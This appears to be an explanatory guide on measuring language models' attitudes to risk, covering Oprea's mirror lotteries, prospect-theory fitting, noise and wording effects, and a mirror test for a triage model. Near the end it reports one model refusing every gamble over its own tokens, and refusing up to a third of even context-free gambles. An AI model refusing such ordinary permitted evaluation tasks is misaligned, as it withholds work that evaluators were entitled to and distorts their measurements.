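*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) re-examined the best-known findings about how people handle risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out what it contains. In the *mirror* version, the experimenter opens all the boxes, adds up the money and divides by 100, which in this example pays $22.50 for certain. The two versions require much the same arithmetic, but only the lottery involves risk. Participants chose between the boxes and a list of sure amounts rising in $1 steps, and the point where they switched gave their valuation.

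Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes the usual results for lotteries. People take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for likely ones, and they do the reverse for losses. This pattern is usually explained by probability weighting. Oprea found the same pattern in mirrors, about 97% as strong as in lotteries. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Participants who strayed furthest from the average payoff in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors (a correlation of 0.68). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

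An attitude to risk cannot explain why someone misprices a guaranteed payment. Oprea concludes that much of people's behaviour in lotteries also consists of mistakes, which they make because a lottery's value is hard to work out.

*Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the original result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The remaining quarter largely priced mirrors correctly while still pricing lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21% of all participants priced a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

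Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a row of the price list at random will tend to land near the middle. The middle is too high for a 10% chance of $25, worth $2.50 on average, and too low for a 90% chance, worth $22.50. When people choose between two options, random answers tend to split evenly. George Wu, one of the critics, ran a test with two-option choices and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. Oprea cites another such test, by Ferdinand Vieider, in which people treated the two almost identically.

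Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average price of a mirror still departed from its true value in the direction of prospect theory. About three-quarters of the mistakes were in that direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained similarly strong. Oprea also says that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to keep trying until they answered correctly, and that errors fell sharply as they progressed.

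Both sides can be right about the data. If most of the error-free participants price mirrors correctly, the median is correct, but a minority with large errors can still shift the average. The two sides disagree about what causes those errors. The direction of the errors doesn't settle this, because most of the price list lies above $2.50, so random answers to that question would also tend to be above $2.50. The correlation between the two tasks doesn't settle it either, because a careless participant is likely to be careless in both. The experiment shows that mistakes can look like attitudes to risk, but it doesn't show how much of people's ordinary risk-taking they explain.

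Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but rejects Oprea's conclusion. He argues that Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general features of perception and regarded its effects as irrational, so finding the same effects without risk supports the theory. Complexity would then help to explain probability weighting rather than replace it. The dispute is partly about the word "preference", which Oprea reserves for what is good for the person choosing and Wakker uses for whatever choices reveal. On either view, a model that misprices a guaranteed payment needs clearer instructions or help with the calculation, and training it to take more or fewer risks would not address the problem.

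### Building a mirror for the triage model

The evaluator writes the decision as a gamble over 100 boxes, then copies it and changes only the sentence that explains how the boxes determine the penalty. With an 8% chance of disease and the hospital's penalties, referring becomes Option A, where 92 boxes carry a penalty of 1 and 8 carry none. Not referring becomes Option B, where 8 boxes carry a penalty of 4 and 92 carry none.

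In the gamble, the evaluator opens one box at random from the chosen option and applies its penalty. In the mirror, the evaluator opens all 100 boxes and applies their average penalty. This is exactly 0.92 for Option A and 0.32 for Option B, so B is correct whatever the model's attitude to risk.

| Choice in the gamble | Choice in the mirror | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Risk aversion or probability weighting |
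| A | A | A misread rule or a failed calculation |
| B | A | A misreading of the mirror alone, or noise |
| B | B | No sign of either problem in this task |

A model that chooses B in both versions but still refers the real patient probably has a different belief about the patient or gives extra weight to missed diagnoses. The boxes cannot reveal that extra weight because they do not involve a diagnosis.

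The evaluator should repeat each version and compare how often the model chooses A. Asking for Option B's lowest and highest possible penalties also helps. In the mirror both are 0.32, so a model that answers 0 and 4 has mistaken it for the gamble. Models that work through the problem before answering may solve the mirror easily. If a model always solves the mirror but chooses A in the gamble, it probably isn't getting the arithmetic wrong.

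### When a model passes the quiz but ignores the rules

A model can answer questions about the payoffs correctly and still not use that information when it chooses. In Oprea's experiment, 12.4% of the participants with perfect comprehension scores still priced a worse prospect above a better one. Sun, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 both the probability and the penalties, so that it only had to pick the better action. It did so between 87% and 90% of the time without reasoning first, and reliably with a medium amount of reasoning. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar gap when models had to match people with partners or objects. A model would appear to aim for a particular standard, then select an outcome that didn't meet it.

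The objection is therefore sound, and a quiz is better at finding misreadings than at proving there are none. Choices with a known right answer, such as the mirror and the deferred referral, are stronger evidence that the model understood the task, because it has to apply the rules to get them right.

If a model passes the quiz but chooses Option A in the mirror, the evaluator can add help in stages. If the choice changes when the prompt repeats the payoff rule next to the options, the model could recall the rule but was not applying it. If the choice changes only when the prompt supplies the totals of 0.92 and 0.32, the model was failing at the calculation. A model that still picks the larger certain penalty may not have understood that smaller is better, or may be pursuing something other than the stated score.

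The quiz can also change the behaviour it is meant to check. Questions about payoffs may have trained Oprea's participants, and they may also train a model that answers them just before deciding. A hospital's triage model will not take a quiz before each patient, so the evaluator should also test its decisions without one. If the model has misread the task, the evaluator can rewrite the prompt and rerun the whole test with the same model, whereas researchers who study people often have to exclude confused participants. In Oprea's case, that meant losing three-quarters of the sample.

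## Measuring attitudes to risk when the probabilities are given

If a model understands its options and the prompt states every probability, a wrong estimate of the odds cannot explain an unusual choice. The remaining explanations are the model's attitude to risk, probability weighting, some other misunderstanding, or noise. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models the same gambles in two forms, with explicit odds or as a list of past outcomes. The leading models all departed further from the choices with the best average payoff when they had only the list. An evaluator who used only lists would have mixed estimation errors with attitudes to risk.

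### Three ways to ask

A *price list*, like the one in Oprea's experiment, changes one feature of a choice from row to row, and the experimenter records where the chooser switches. It is quick, and it can include a row with an obviously right answer to check comprehension. It gives a range rather than a number, so it suits a rough comparison of many models, or of one model before and after training.

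A *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that a chooser values exactly as much as a gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. A *risk-neutral* chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, switches from the gamble to the sure amount at 10 tokens, and a risk-averse one switches at a lower amount. Certainty equivalents put gambles with different payoffs and probabilities on one scale, which makes them the best choice for fitting formulas, but measuring them takes many questions. The spacing of the sure amounts also matters. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) spaced them logarithmically, which puts more of them near the bottom of the range, where the certainty equivalents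 of low-probability gambles lie.

In a *budget allocation*, the chooser decides how much of a sum to put at risk, so a single answer shows how cautious the chooser is. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. A chooser whose utility is the square root of money would stake about 38% of what it has. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking choosers would both stake everything, so the task is poor at telling them apart.

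In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a task of this kind to five models and 120 people. Each player saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the one that held a coin. People staked about 25% when the colours were split 6 to 4 and much more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked under 30%. All five models almost always picked the likelier colour, so the differences in stakes don't come from mistakes about which colour that was.

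### The Holt and Laury list

Economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known price list in 2002. In every row, the safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky option pays $3.85 or $0.10. Only the chance of the higher prize changes from row to row, and within each row it is the same for both options. The last three columns show the choices of three imaginary choosers.

| Chance of higher prize | Safe option, average | Risky option, average | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | Squares the probability |
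|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | safe | safe | safe |
| 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | safe | safe | safe |
| 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | safe | safe | safe |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | safe | safe | safe |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | risky | safe | safe |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | risky | safe | safe |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | risky | risky | risky |
| 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | risky | risky | risky |
| 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | risky | risky | risky |
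| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | risky | risky | risky |

If *p* is the chance of the higher prize, the safe option pays 1.60 + 0.40*p* on average and the risky option pays 0.10 + 3.75*p*. These are equal when 1.50 = 3.35*p*, or *p* = 44.8%. A risk-neutral chooser therefore makes four safe choices and then switches. The last row is the comprehension check, since it offers a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

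Suppose a model makes six safe choices. The usual interpretation is that its utility is curved, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A common formula is u(x) = x^(1−r), where r = 0 means no curvature and a larger r means more curvature. With r = 0.5, utility is the square root of money. When the chance of the higher payoff is 60%, the expected utility of the safe option is 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.354, and that of the risky option is 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.304. At 70%, the safe option has an expected utility of 1.369 and the risky option 1.468, so a model with this r switches to the risky option. Any r between about 0.41 and 0.68 produces six safe choices.

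A chooser that values money in proportion to the amount, with no curvature, can make the same six choices if it mishandles the stated probabilities. It prefers the safe option whenever it treats the chance of the higher prize as less than 44.8%, so it switches between the 60% and 70% rows if it treats 60% as less than that and 70% as more. Squaring every probability would do this, since it turns 60% into 36% and 70% into 49%. These choices don't show whether the chooser is this one or the one with square-root utility, which handles the probabilities correctly.

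### Separating curvature from weighting

Adding $10 to every prize separates the two. The chooser who squares probabilities still needs a weight of 44.8% to switch, because the gaps between the prizes haven't changed, so it makes six safe choices again. For the chooser with square-root utility, the prizes now lie on a flatter stretch of the curve. Its break-even chance falls from 63% to 47%, and it makes only four safe choices. (This assumes that the chooser values each prize as stated and doesn't add it to existing wealth.)

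Gambles that pay one prize or nothing, like win bets on horses, can't separate our two choosers, whatever the prize. Both value a 10% chance of $100 at $1, and a 50% chance of $100 at $25. When testing a model, the evaluator can hold the probability fixed and vary two prizes, both above zero, to reveal the curvature. The evaluator can then hold the prizes fixed and vary the probability to trace the weighting.

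*Prospect theory* combines the two in one formula. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and a smaller gain *y* otherwise has the value

V = w(p) × v(x) + [1 − w(p)] × v(y)

The value function v handles amounts, and the weighting function w handles probabilities:

- for a gain, v(x) = x^α
- for a loss of size x, v(−x) = −λ × x^β
- w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

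An α below 1 gives the usual concave curve for gains. Loss aversion is a λ above 1, and measuring it requires gambles that mix gains with losses. A chooser with a γ of 1 weights probabilities at their stated values, while one with a γ somewhat below 1 overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman's typical values for people were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ and 0.61 for γ in gains. On the Holt and Laury list, an α of 0.88 alone produces four safe choices, a γ of 0.61 alone produces five, and the two together produce six. An evaluator who attributed all six to curvature would estimate an r of at least 0.41, although the true r in this example is 0.12.

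### What studies of language models have found

Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices of their 20 models and of 360 people. Besides curvature and weighting, this version has two parameters for *decisiveness*, which is how reliably a chooser picks the option it values more. Each could range from 0.01, which makes choices nearly random, to 1,000. The table gives some of the results for gambles with stated odds.

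| Chooser | Curvature (1 = none) | Weighting (1 = none) | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.1's choices were nothing like those of an average person, even though the first two columns give it almost exactly the same attitudes. The leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, chose much as an expected-value maximiser would (correlations of 0.86 to 1), whereas the correlation for people was 0.14. In the fitted formula, decisiveness accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Ge and colleagues fitted a more standard version, with a single number for decisiveness and a separate one for loss aversion, the estimates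 for people fell to 0.04 for curvature and 0.13 for weighting. Both versions fit about equally well. The study had only three basic pairs of gambles, too few to determine the parameters, and Ge and colleagues advise against treating them as precise.

Other estimates of weighting differ even in direction. Li and colleagues found that all five of their models exaggerated high probabilities and understated low ones more than people did, the opposite of the usual human pattern. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a Qwen model showed almost no curvature (1.06) or weighting (1.00) for gains.

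Loss aversion looks more consistent when the odds are known. The same Qwen model had a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.54. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found values from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models, compared with about 2 in people. Prospect theory was still the best-fitting formula for eight of the nine, partly because it captured a preference for sure amounts over gambles with the same average payoff. In a card game with unknown odds, Li and colleagues estimated higher loss aversion for four of their five models than for people, so the findings with known odds may not extend to tasks in which the model has to learn them.

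Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with a stated average return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. They scored each investment as

average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²)

where β here measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Take an investment that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The break-even β is 5 ÷ 875, or 0.0057, so Qwen would choose the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one. These models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The formula also has no term for weighting, so any distortion of the odds would end up in β.

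Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models and found many of them close to risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent for the 50% chance of 20 tokens rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. A value of 9.49 counts as neutral because the offers rose in steps of one token, and a model that switches between 9 and 10 scores about 9.5.

The models' neutrality over a few tokens did not extend to large sums. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the smallest gamble at about 10% below its average and the largest at 24% below. GPT-5.6 Sol went from no discount to about 8%. A fixed r cannot explain these increases, because it implies the same percentage discount at every scale (6.7% for square-root utility). An evaluator who plans to trust a model with large sums should therefore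 test it with large sums. These gambles all had even odds, so they cannot show how the models weight small chances. Mikaelson and colleagues also did not try to separate risk aversion from the falling value of extra money.

Their written scenarios show how other concerns can look like an attitude to risk. Claude Opus 5 had to choose between two funds for a teachers' pension scheme. It calculated that the riskier fund had the higher average return, but chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. This choice would be counted as risk aversion in a fitted formula, although the stated reason was about how much the money is worth to the pensioners. When models chose an option with a lower average payoff, most of them stated the average in at least 93% of their answers and rarely got it wrong. Faulty arithmetic was therefore seldom the cause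 of these choices, if the written reasoning reflects how the models decided, which is uncertain.

### How training changes the measurements

Training for mathematical reasoning appears to make models more decisive without changing their attitudes to risk much. Ge and colleagues compared the conversational and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found almost the same curvature (0.84 and 0.85). Decisiveness was much higher in the mathematical version, at 1,000 versus 57 for gains and 403 versus 0.01 for losses. Someone who saw only that the mathematical version chose the option with the better average outcome more often might have concluded that it was less risk-averse.

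That comparison assumes the formula describes both versions. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested this assumption by fitting a wide range of utility functions to choices between random lotteries, then predicting new choices. The best function predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, but only 70% of those made by the same model before that training. For a reasoning model built on Llama, it predicted 60%, not far above a coin toss. A risk parameter for the reasoning model would mean very little, so evaluators should check how well a formula predicts new choices before they interpret its parameters.

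Developers can also train a model towards a chosen attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B towards two values of β, a nearly risk-neutral 0.0001 and a more cautious 0.0045, and its choices matched the targets closely. Wang and colleagues found further training more reliable than prompts, which moved models in the right direction but not by a controlled amount. Liu, Tang and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse answers to match the risk attitudes of described people, and report improvement in the parameters that govern losses. But if the real fault is distorted weighting, training towards a lower β could produce the right choices on the training gambles and the wrong ones elsewhere.

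### Cautious bids in the St Petersburg game

A model can bid low for a gamble, and so look cautious, without valuing gambles in a cautious way. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the average is infinite, yet people will usually pay only a few dollars to play.

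The models appeared to share this caution. When asked for the most they would pay, 26 of the 28 models named a finite amount, with a median of $10. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if none came up heads. This makes the average payoff exactly $21, one dollar for each toss and one for the final prize. This time, 26 of the 28 models fell into the category for bids at a mathematical limit, which in most cases meant exactly $21.

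The shortened game never pays more than the original, and after 20 tails it always pays less. Since the median bid for the original was $10, at least eleven models must have offered more for the worse game. No utility curve or weighting function consistent with preferring more money to less can produce that pattern. A chooser with square-root utility, for example, would value the original at $5.83 and the shortened game at $5.82. Most likely, the models used two methods. They gave a conventional answer when the average was infinite and calculated the average when they could.

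Not knowing that the average payout is infinite doesn't explain the models' low bids. When the prompt asked models to calculate the average first, 23 of the 28 still named a finite amount, and Huang and colleagues had already excluded models that couldn't do the calculation. Doubts about whether anyone could pay the largest prizes might justify a finite bid, but not a lower bid than for the shortened game.

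Other variations also produced bids at obvious limits. When the models had $10,000 for 100 rounds, 13 of the 28 offered the full $100 per round. Asking them to "imagine you are a human" had a limited effect. In the runs with the least randomness, it raised the number of humanlike response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, and 73 patterns stayed in the same category. Huang and colleagues defined humanlike patterns from earlier research and did not give the same prompts to people, so the counts of humanlike patterns are less reliable than the comparison between the two games.

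Evaluators should measure caution with at least two related gambles whose values must fall in a known order. A model that gets the order wrong doesn't have a risk attitude that a single number can describe, though one that gets it right may still be following a rule of thumb.

### Lotteries the model may have read about

Participants in an experiment have rarely studied the literature on it, but a language model's training data may include hundreds of discussions of the St Petersburg game or the Holt and Laury list. The model might then repeat the typical human answer or the textbook one, and the result would reflect those discussions rather than the model's attitude to risk.

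Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models copy what they read about people's choices. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B summaries of research on loss aversion, then offered them coin-toss bets. The summaries reported loss-aversion coefficients (λ) of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and the models' own loss aversion followed the reported figure, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which invites imitation. The research summaries were also supplied in the prompt, so the test shows how published findings could influence a model but not how much they already have through training.

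Using new numbers offers some protection against recalled answers. Li and colleagues reworded classic tasks and changed the payoffs, Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble famous ones without duplicating them, and Wang and colleagues generated lotteries at random. An evaluator can do the same with the Holt and Laury list by multiplying every prize by 7.3, which gives $14.60 or $11.68 against about $28.11 or $0.73. Under either a fixed r or a fixed weighting of the odds, the number of safe choices should stay the same. If a model makes six safe choices on the famous list and four on the new one, its answers on the famous list may come from recall, though the model may instead be sensitive to the size of the stakes. Repeating the test with other multipliers helps to distinguish the two, because an effect of stakes should change gradually with the multiplier, while recall should affect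 only the original list.

### Payoffs that nobody pays

Economists pay people according to their choices because people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they do when money is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues note that Holt and Laury found people became more risk-averse as the stakes rose when the payoffs were real. A language model has no money of its own, so telling it that it will receive $3.85 may not work as an incentive.

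Mikaelson and colleagues tried to make the tokens matter by saying that the final number would determine how much computing power the recipient got, how strongly developers would steer its later behaviour towards helpfulness, or how much money a person received. Of 42 usable comparisons with plain tokens, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 did not respond to these stated stakes. The changes show that some models are sensitive to what they are told a payoff is, but not that they believed it, since a model imitating a person with something to lose would also be cautious.

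A model's valuation of a gamble can also depend on who receives the tokens. Kimi K3 valued the 50% chance of 20 tokens at 9.60 when the tokens were its own and at 7.76 when they belonged to a person, which may reflect a guess about what people want. If the prompt doesn't name the recipient, the model has to assume one. Some models also refuse to gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every gamble over its own tokens, and in one test with no context it refused up to a third of the time, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Averaging only the gambles that a model accepts could give a misleading picture of its caution.

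How much it matters that the payoffs are never delivered depends on what the measurement is for. A hospital's triage model will never receive a penalty in use either. The numbers 1 and 4 will appear in its prompt, much as tokens do in a test, so its response to stated payoffs is close to the behaviour the hospital needs to predict. For a model that will manage real money, the evaluator should add trials with small sums in the actual trading system, though caution can grow with the stakes. Sun, Min and colleagues found that most of their six models kept the same order of caution across flying a drone, sorting patients and investing, but a hospital can't use that order to work out the probability at which a given model will refer a patient.

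## Telling a stable preference from noise and wording effects

A model that answers at random can look cautious, because on the Holt and Laury list it will average five safe choices out of ten, one more than a risk-neutral chooser makes. Under the formula for curved utility, five safe choices imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41, which is mild risk aversion. In about 38% of runs, the model would make six or more safe choices, at least as many as a chooser with square-root utility.

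Completely random answers are easy to spot. A consistent chooser switches from safe to risky at most once, and only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit that pattern. Occasional mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a chooser answers each row at random with probability e and otherwise picks the option it prefers. If it would make s safe choices without mistakes, its average on a ten-row list is

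s + e × (5 − s)

Mistakes move the count towards five, so a chooser looks more cautious than it is if s is below five, and bolder than it is if s is above five.

### A spurious link between ability and caution

Several earlier experiments found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) argues that this link may come from mistakes rather than preferences. Low scorers make more mistakes, and on most of the price lists in those experiments, mistakes increased the number of safe choices.

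To test this, they invited a random sample of Danish adults to complete two price lists online, about a year apart. Every gamble had even odds. On the first list, the safe option paid 30 or 50 crowns, and the risky one paid 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220. A risk-neutral person makes two safe choices there, so mistakes add 3e to the number of safe choices. On the second list, a risk-neutral person makes five safe choices. A moderately risk-averse person makes more, so mistakes lower that person's count.

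The participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 pattern puzzles. In Andersson and colleagues' 2013 working paper, higher scores correlated with fewer safe choices on the first list (−0.073 among 1,756 people) and more safe choices on the second (0.114 among 1,142 people). The correlation also changed sign between the lists among the 905 people who took part in both. The effects are small, at most about 0.2 of a safe choice for a typical difference in ability. But if people with higher ability really were less risk-averse, they would have made fewer safe choices on both lists.

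The researchers then combined the lists and estimated risk aversion and noise together. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, people with higher ability seemed slightly less risk-averse, but this relation was no longer statistically significant when they let noise vary between people. Higher ability instead predicted less noise. For age, noise had hidden a difference in risk aversion. Older people were noisier, and they turned out to be less risk-averse than younger people only after the researchers allowed for this.

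Comparisons between AI models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two versions of a model have the same attitude to risk, which leads to two safe choices on a list of ten, but the older version answers at random 40% of the time. The older version will average 3.2 safe choices, and a developer may conclude that the new version is bolder. On a second list, where the same attitude produces eight safe choices, the older version will average 6.8 and look bolder. Averaging the two lists gives five for both versions. The gap between the lists can also be used to estimate the noise, because answering at random a fraction *e* of the time shrinks the gap from 6 to 6 × (1 − *e*), or 3.6 here. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, recommend this kind of balanced design, along with a statistical model in which noise can differ between people.

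### Two standard models of noise

The calculation above assumes *slips*, which are equally likely in every row. The main alternative is *logit choice*, the formula used earlier for noisy referrals, in which errors become rarer as the gap between the options grows:

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × [utility of X − utility of Y]))

On the Holt and Laury list, a risk-neutral chooser with a precision λ of 2 per dollar picks the worse option 42% of the time in the fourth row, where the average payoffs differ by 16 cents, but only 2% of the time in the last row, where they differ by $1.85. A chooser that instead picks at random in 20% of rows picks the worse option 10% of the time in both. An evaluator can therefore tell the two kinds of noise apart by repeating one close choice and one easy one.

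Logit choice has a flaw when analysts combine it with the usual utility formulas. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, illustrate it with a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. The table shows their example with λ = 1. It uses the version of the utility formula that divides by 1 − r, which also works when r is above 1. At r = 1, utility is the logarithm of money.

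| Risk aversion, r | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Utility of $5 minus utility of gamble | Predicted chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | −1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 0.22 | 44% |

As r rises, the gamble is worth less to the chooser, but above an r of about 0.75, the predicted chance of taking it goes up. This happens because a high r squeezes together the utilities of all amounts above $1, and the logit formula predicts near-indifference when the gap in utility is small.

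Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with the two most common utility formulas, this happens at some level of risk aversion for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. As a result, the same behaviour can fit two very different attitudes to risk, so a model that gambles 33% of the time could have an r of 0.32 or 2. Estimates for very cautious choosers also come out too low. When Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 people, the standard method gave an average r of 0.66, and a method without the flaw gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse people, the figures were 1.46 and 1.87.

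Their alternative puts the noise in r itself. On each occasion the chooser acts on a slightly different r, and it gambles when that r falls below the break-even value of 0.19. Raising its typical r then always makes gambling less likely. But as Sung and Wincelberg (2026) point out in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, a risk-averse chooser in this model would never pick the riskier of two gambles with the same average, so researchers often have to add slips as well. They also show that letting noise differ between people and between pairs of options doesn't fix the usual formulas, and they propose other utility formulas. Buchanan and Foster avoided the problem in their study of language models by choosing a formula in which utility changes in proportion to the risk parameter.

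### Repeating, reordering and rewording

An evaluator can measure noise in a language model's answers directly by asking the same question many times. Each repeat should be in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and should use the same randomness setting (the *temperature*) as the deployed model. But consistent answers don't prove that a preference is stable, because the model may favour an option's label rather than the option itself.

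Swapping the options, as in the comprehension checks, exposes this bias and lets the evaluator measure it. Buchanan and Foster offered their twelve models pairs of identical portfolios, where an unbiased chooser would pick each label half the time. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always picked the same label. The bias mattered mainly when the options were identical or nearly so, and the researchers removed it by asking every question in both orders. If A's lead is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks A, then

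corrected preference = ½ × (A's lead in the original order − A's lead after the swap)

For example, if option A's lead changes from 1.4 to −0.6 after the swap, the preference for the first portfolio is 1.0 and the bonus for the A label is 0.4.

The evaluator should then reword the question without changing the payoffs, and vary the format, for instance by replacing a price list with a budget allocation. Adding an option that nobody should want, like the deferred referral, also helps here. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed slightly for Llama-3.1-8B and a great deal for Gemma 4.

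The last step is to work out how much of the variation comes from each source. Suppose an evaluator asks six models what sure amount they value as much as a 50% chance of 20 tokens, using five wordings and 20 repeats of each. In this invented example:

- Repeated answers to the same wording have a variance of 1.00, which is sampling noise.
- A model's averages for the five wordings have a variance of 0.45. Sampling noise accounts for 1.00 ÷ 20 = 0.05 of this, so wording accounts for 0.40.
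- The six models' overall averages have a variance of 1.69. Leftover wording effects (0.40 ÷ 5) and sampling noise (1.00 ÷ 100) account for 0.09, which leaves 1.60 for stable differences between the models.

The evaluator can now calculate how much of the variation between models' scores would be stable under other designs, assuming that each wording affects each model differently.

| Answers per model | Stable share of variance |
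|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 20, all with one wording | 78% |
| Unlimited, all with one wording | 80% |
| 20, spread over five wordings | 92% |
| 100, spread over five wordings | 95% |

Twenty answers spread over five wordings are better evidence of a stable preference than any number of answers to a single wording, because repeating the same wording averages out sampling noise but not the effect of the wording.

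### Why it helps to measure twice

Some error remains even after averaging, and it makes the measured attitude look less closely related to other behaviour than it is. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether models that value the gamble more highly also refer fewer borderline patients. With one answer per model, each extra token a model says the gamble is worth goes with 4 fewer referrals per 100 patients. The true effect is larger, because nearly half the variation in single answers is error unrelated to referrals.

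A second answer, to a differently worded question, lets us correct for this. The errors in the two answers are unrelated, so the answers vary together only because of the stable part, and their covariance estimates the stable variance of 1.60. Multiplying the original effect by the ratio of total variance to stable variance gives a corrected estimate of 4 × 3.00 ÷ 1.60 = 7.5 fewer referrals.

The correction works only if the two answers don't share an error. Two answers to the same wording share its effect, so their covariance would be 2.00 and the estimate only 6. Duplicates on the same price list share its pull towards five safe choices, so the second measurement should use a list skewed the other way. With only six models, even a sound correction would be imprecise. (The same arithmetic applies to noise in reported beliefs.)

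### Do language models have stable attitudes to risk?

Sun, Min and colleagues found that six models mostly kept the same order of caution across three tasks, which suggests that most have a stable level of caution relative to the others. In 100 trials of each task, each model judged how risky a situation was and then chose from a five-level scale of caution. Grok 4 was the most cautious model in the triage and investing tasks but the boldest in the drone task. The other five kept the same order in all three. This would happen by chance about once in 14,400 times, or at most once in 2,400 if we allow for the researchers having set Grok aside after seeing the results. The result is good evidence of a stable ranking, though among very few models. The models' ranking by how strongly they reacted to rising risk was not stable.

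In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested 50 models with five methods and asked each question 100 times. The models described their own attitude to risk, rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, decided how much of $10 to bet, picked one of six gambles and divided money in an investment scenario. Ouyang and colleagues report that each model had a stable "risk persona" across the tasks and larger sums. Further training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more cautious, even when the prompt told them to seek risk, which suggests the caution doesn't depend only on the prompt.

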